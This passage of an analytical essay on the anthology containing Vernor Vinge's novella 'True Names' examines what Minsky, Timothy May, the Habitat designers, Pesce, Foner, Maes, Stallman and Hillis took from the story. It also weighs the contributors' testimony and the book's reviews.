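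Charteris's case is harder. She and the copy exist at the same time, so she can die while it carries on, and since she expects another stroke, she may feel that the question is about more than words. She also plans to give the copy faster processors, and Minsky imagines it "unthinkably enhanced". A mind with far greater powers would soon stop passing from state to state as hers did. He could reply that people change as they age and nobody thinks they become someone else, but he offers no way to decide how much change is too much. Asking the copy wouldn't help, because it would claim to be her in any case.

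### Advice to AI researchers

Minsky thought that computers were already becoming large enough and that the main thing missing was knowledge. He ends by advising researchers to look for good ways to "connect structures with functions through the use of symbols". A chair's structure is its legs and seat, and its function is to be sat on. A program that knew only the structure would never think of sitting on a crate. Minsky wanted machines to have symbols that would do for them what the sign on the architect's door does for people. Asked when anyone would manage it, he replies, 'Never say "Never".'

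Singh noted in 2003 that hardly anyone had implemented much of Minsky's theory despite the book's popularity, partly because Minsky had scattered its mechanisms in fragments throughout the text. By 1991 Minsky was urging researchers to combine symbols with neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. The systems that eventually learned to converse and write programs are mostly very large neural networks trained on text. They link words to uses, but they learn these links from examples instead of relying on symbols their designers laid out in advance. Researchers can read every number inside such a network and still not know how it reached an answer, much as Minsky expected of anyone who could see the brain's wiring clearly.

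## What the other contributors took from Vinge

Timothy May, the two designers of Habitat and the virtual reality developer Mark Pesce say that *True Names* shaped their work. Most of the other contributors write about subjects that also appear in the novella, such as surveillance and programs that act on their own. Danny Hillis, Pattie Maes and Richard Stallman do so without mentioning Vinge.

### May and crypto anarchy

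May had been a physicist at Intel before he turned to cryptography. Abbate quotes his essay, in which he says *True Names* "riveted" him in 1986. It fitted with the work of David Chaum, a cryptographer who had designed untraceable digital cash. Chaum's work led May to think people could build a whole economy on anonymous dealings, "a cryptographically based version of Vinge's True Names".

May wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in mid-1988. When he posted it online, he recalled handing it out at the Crypto '88 conference and reading it aloud at the founding meeting of the Cypherpunks in September 1992 (May, 1992). In it, he forecasts that two people will be able to sign a contract without either learning "the True Name, or legal identity, of the other".

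May's essay for the anthology, "True Nyms and Crypto Anarchy", is the longest in the book. He asks why people accept that governments issue their names and decide which names are true. His alternative is the digital pseudonym. The owner of a pseudonym signs messages with a secret key, and anybody can check the signature against a matching public key. This prevents others from posing as the pseudonym without revealing who owns it. May expects reputation to keep people honest, since someone who has spent years building up a pseudonym will not want to ruin it. Vinge's Coven works in much the same way, since its members have dealt with each other for years.

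May calls the result crypto anarchy, because governments can't regulate or tax dealings they can't trace. He admits he has "very little faith in democracy" and is pleased that cryptography would put people's affairs beyond the reach of the majority, which he calls "the mob".

The technical ideas here came from Chaum and other cryptographers. Vinge showed May people living by those ideas and gave him the term "true names" for the identities they hid. In a message to the Cypherpunks list, May listed Vinge, Chaum and the novelists Orson Scott Card, Neal Stephenson and John Brunner as major influences on the group. He added that Vinge knew about the story's role and was generally pleased.

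### Habitat and virtual reality

Morningstar and Farmer started building Habitat in 1985 for owners of the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer. They write that a tradition of science fiction about hackers, "notably" *True Names*, inspired Habitat, and they put Vinge's face on its money.

The main conclusion of Morningstar and Farmer's *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* is that what people do with each other in a cyberspace defines it more than the technology does. This is close to the novella's idea that imagination can make up for a slow connection. According to Vinge's introduction, a central idea of the story was that a worldwide network would be "a kind of place for its users". Habitat gave its users such a place on cheap home computers.

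In Farmer's *Habitat Anecdotes* (1988), the designers' power over Habitat is often in tension with the players' trust in them. Vinge's warlocks fear the government, but they don't have this problem because no company owns the world they meet in. Farmer also describes five types of user and an economy that behaved in ways nobody had planned.

Pesce makes the largest claim for Vinge. He co-created VRML, a language for putting three-dimensional scenes on the Web, and writes in "True Magic" that people devoted their careers to realising Vinge's vision and that "I was one of them". He thinks magic is the most accurate way to describe cyberspace, because a virtual object has its properties only if the people present agree on them. He finds a spell no more childish a metaphor than the trashcan on a computer's desktop. The warlocks' spells also change the world outside cyberspace, since they act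 on real computers. Pesce considers Pollack and Erythrina "decidedly post-human" by the end of the story.

Minsky had already defended the magical scenery as a useful set of symbols. Pesce goes further and treats belief as part of what the objects are, which seems too strong. A player who stops believing in a locked door still can't walk through it, because the program prevents it.

There are also reasons to be careful with Pesce's testimony. Wired's *TechnoPagans* (1995), a profile written four years before his essay, credits William Gibson instead, describing Pesce as having read the account of cyberspace in *Neuromancer* as "a call to arms". And by the time the anthology came out, Pesce was co-writing a screenplay of *True Names*, according to *A Scientist's Art*, Hafner's (2001) New York Times profile of Vinge. He may well have loved both books, but the screenplay gave him a reason to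 promote *True Names*.

### The essays on related subjects

Leonard Foner, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, points out that the novella's plot depends on secret identities and on communications that even a national government can't read. He sees the story as a warning of "a panopticon of unimaginable proportions", a reference to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch any inmate at any time. Foner thinks society will become like this if the public can't use strong cryptography.

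Alan Wexelblat's "How Is the NII Like a Prison?" is also about surveillance, and John M. Ford, a science fiction writer, contributed "Eventful History: Version 1.x". Abbate looks for Vinge's influence throughout the anthology and cites neither piece, so they probably contain little direct evidence of it.

Maes's essay, *Intelligent Software* (1995), explains three ways to build software agents, programs that act for their users. The example is an executive who forwards every e-mail about meetings to an assistant. The executive can write a rule for the agent to follow. Engineers can instead give the agent enough general knowledge about bosses, assistants and meetings to work out what to do. Or the agent can watch the executive, notice the habit and offer to take over. Maes prefers the third way because the first relies on the user's programming skill and nobody had managed to write down enough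 common sense for the second.

Maes also describes breeding new agents by combining the ones their owners rate highest. She expects that there will eventually be an "electronic ecosystem" in which useful agents reproduce and the rest die out. Of the ideas in these essays, this is the closest to the Mailman, which also grew inside the world's networks. She expects some parasites, but her worries are more practical. She asks whether people should be responsible for what their agents do, and how an agent can keep its owner's secrets.

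In Stallman's *The Right to Read*, a student in 2047 named Dan Halbert wants to lend his computer to Lissa Lenz, whose own has broken. Every book reports who is reading it, and Dan could go to prison if Lissa read his books. He gives her his password so the authorities will think he is reading them. Vinge's hackers protect themselves by hiding their identities, but Dan can't hide his, so he protects Lissa by letting her use it.

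In *A Time of Transition*, Hillis (1997) observes that engineers plot computing progress on a scale where each step is ten times the last, which makes exponential growth look like a reassuring straight line. On an ordinary scale, the same curve shoots upwards towards "a singularity, where the rules break down". Hillis thinks society is changing from one stable form to another, because better machines help people build still better ones. He expects people to become small parts of a larger organism made of humans and technology, a prospect he finds both frightening and thrilling. He compares scepticism about this change to a caterpillar's scepticism about butterflies.

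Neither Hillis nor Stallman wrote his piece in answer to Vinge. Both pieces appeared in the February 1997 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, according to the Long Now Foundation's list of Hillis's articles and a note to Stallman's story.

### Whose politics?

May and Foner both want ordinary people to have strong cryptography, but they disagree about what will guarantee that access. May prefers technical solutions to laws because he thinks a legislature's views hardly matter if the mathematics is sound and the software is everywhere. Foner argues that the important questions are political: "Who gets to use it? Who gets to break it?"

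This was actively disputed in the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The government's own encryption standard, adopted in 1976, used a key so short that in 1997 people broke it by trying keys until one worked. Vinge had anticipated these problems. His hero distrusts the government's standard encryption and uses methods that have leaked out of universities over the NSA's objections.

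Foner's argument has held up better than May's so far. Abbate observes that by around 2010 strong encryption was legal and common, yet governments still enforced their laws and most people still accepted them. May had expected the technology to change that. The novella also supports Foner. The agents who catch Pollack find him through his novels, so they never need to break his encryption, and stronger encryption would not have protected him.

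Abbate also objects that May misreads the story as anarcho-capitalist, meaning that it favours free markets without a state. She points out that Vinge's hackers have little respect for private property, and that power in their world belongs to whoever has the most hardware and skill, an arrangement she calls technocracy.

She is right about the novella but perhaps a little hard on May. The sentence she objects to describes the economy he wanted to build, which he called a version of *True Names*, and he knew he was mixing sources. In the *Cyphernomicon*, his long guide to the Cypherpunks' ideas, he lists two motivations for crypto anarchy, Vinge's story and Ayn Rand. The capitalism probably came from Rand, whose novel *Atlas Shrugged* has a valley where industrialists hide from the state. May thought cryptography could do the hiding much more easily.

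Other libertarians have claimed the story. It shared the Libertarian Futurist Society's Hall of Fame award for classic fiction in 2007, and Grossberg and Hibbert, in *A cyberspace, cyberpunk landmark*, praise its themes of anarchism and transhumanism. But the story's ending doesn't fit any of these readings very well, because everyone's freedom depends on Erythrina's goodwill, and a crypto anarchist wants a world in which nobody has to rely on that.

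Vinge sounded less certain than May about where technology would lead. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview with Kelly, he said that technology was neutral in that it needs people to express itself, but that human intervention was becoming a weaker constraint on it. That view is hard to reconcile with confidence that the right software will set people free.

### How good is the testimony?

Frenkel, who chose the contributors, was Vinge's editor. A book assembled this way can show that some accomplished people admired *True Names*, but not how many others had never heard of it. Frenkel also included many pieces that don't mention the story, which is odd. If he could have filled the book with tributes from computer scientists, he would presumably have used more of them.

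The contributors were also a narrow sample. At least five of the ten besides Minsky had links to MIT. Maes had worked there with Minsky on robots, Foner was at the Media Lab, and Tor's description of the book introduces Stallman as an MIT research affiliate. Pesce had dropped out of the university. Hillis was Minsky's student, and *The Next Magic Kingdom, Future Perfect* (Remnick, 1997) describes him working there on parallel computers, hoping to give a machine enough power to begin thinking for itself. The contributors closest to AI research thus came largely from one institution, where Minsky was a founding figure, so their presence in the book is weak evidence of what AI researchers elsewhere thought of Vinge.

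The other contributors also show almost no interest in the Singularity, the idea that later made Vinge famous. Minsky and Maes don't discuss it, and Hillis uses the word only for the shape of a curve. Pesce does discuss it, and reads the novella's last lines as a promise that everyone will share in it.

The best evidence predates the anthology, so it was not produced to please an editor in 1996. May used Vinge's phrase in 1988, and Habitat's money had Vinge's face on it. Hillis recommended the story in 1992, in an article for the journal *Daedalus* on why parallel computing matters. Virtual worlds were one of his main examples, and a note referred readers to Gibson or to *True Names* for an idea of what they might be like. Abbate cites this while suggesting that the demands of cyberspace inspired builders of computers, though she concedes that Hillis never credits Vinge with inspiring him.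 He had invented his parallel machine by 1983, and Remnick gives a different motive for it. The note does show that a leading computer designer thought the novella worth recommending as a guide to virtual worlds.

According to the entry for *True Names ... and Other Dangers* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, Stallman used to say that the story "expresses the spirit of hacking best". He was praising how well Vinge had captured an existing culture, and didn't say that the story had changed what he did.

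Kelly wrote in his introduction to the 1995 interview that many Internet veterans said *True Names* influenced their ideas about how to govern it. He doesn't name them, but the anthology's evidence is also strongest on privacy and anonymity. Abbate adds a technical example from outside the book, a 2000 work in which the computer scientists Kirstie Bellman and Christopher Landauer cited the novella alongside research papers to support filling virtual worlds with more independent software agents.

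Hafner's profile appeared in August 2001, four months before the anthology. She reports that companies were hiring Vinge to help them imagine the future, and that one of the consultants he worked with credited him with helping to turn around at least two technology firms. This is better evidence of his reputation in business than of the novella's effect on computing. Vinge told her that his ideas about the future of computers came from watching them for years, not from "some great research insight".

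### The reviews

Publishers Weekly called the anthology remarkable and liked the testimonials from pioneers best, but complained of its "wildly unbalanced political stance". The reviewer counted a quarter of the essayists as crypto-anarchists and thought their faith in secrecy "sits poorly after September 11", because secrecy also helps terrorists and tyrants. The reviewer suggested that Frenkel should have looked for other voices, such as the novelist Bruce Sterling or the computer scientist David Gelernter.

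The complaint about balance is fair, but the reviewer's count looks too high. May is the only contributor who clearly fits the label. The reviewer probably counted Foner, who wanted the law to protect access to cryptography rather than become irrelevant. The reviewer also says Minsky and Hillis show the deepest understanding of Vinge's vision, which is strange because Hillis never mentions Vinge.

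Kirkus Reviews found the essays uneven, judging that May's added little and Minsky's was thoughtful, and advised people to buy the book for the novella and treat the rest as a bonus. Gyford (2003), in *Creating a 1980s virtual world*, felt that a lot of essays, mostly about cryptography, were "padding the volume out". May and Foner do fill about two fifths of the pages between Vinge's introduction and the novella.

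Much of the material was also old by the time the book was published. Maes's essay, for example, begins with video recorders blinking 12:00 because nobody can set the clock. The Habitat pieces aged better. Gyford thought the first was among the best in the book and still relevant, despite its outdated hardware. Farmer reread his 1988 account when he put it back online in April 2026, and was struck by how much of it still held true. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, but players do still quarrel with the companies that run their virtual worlds.
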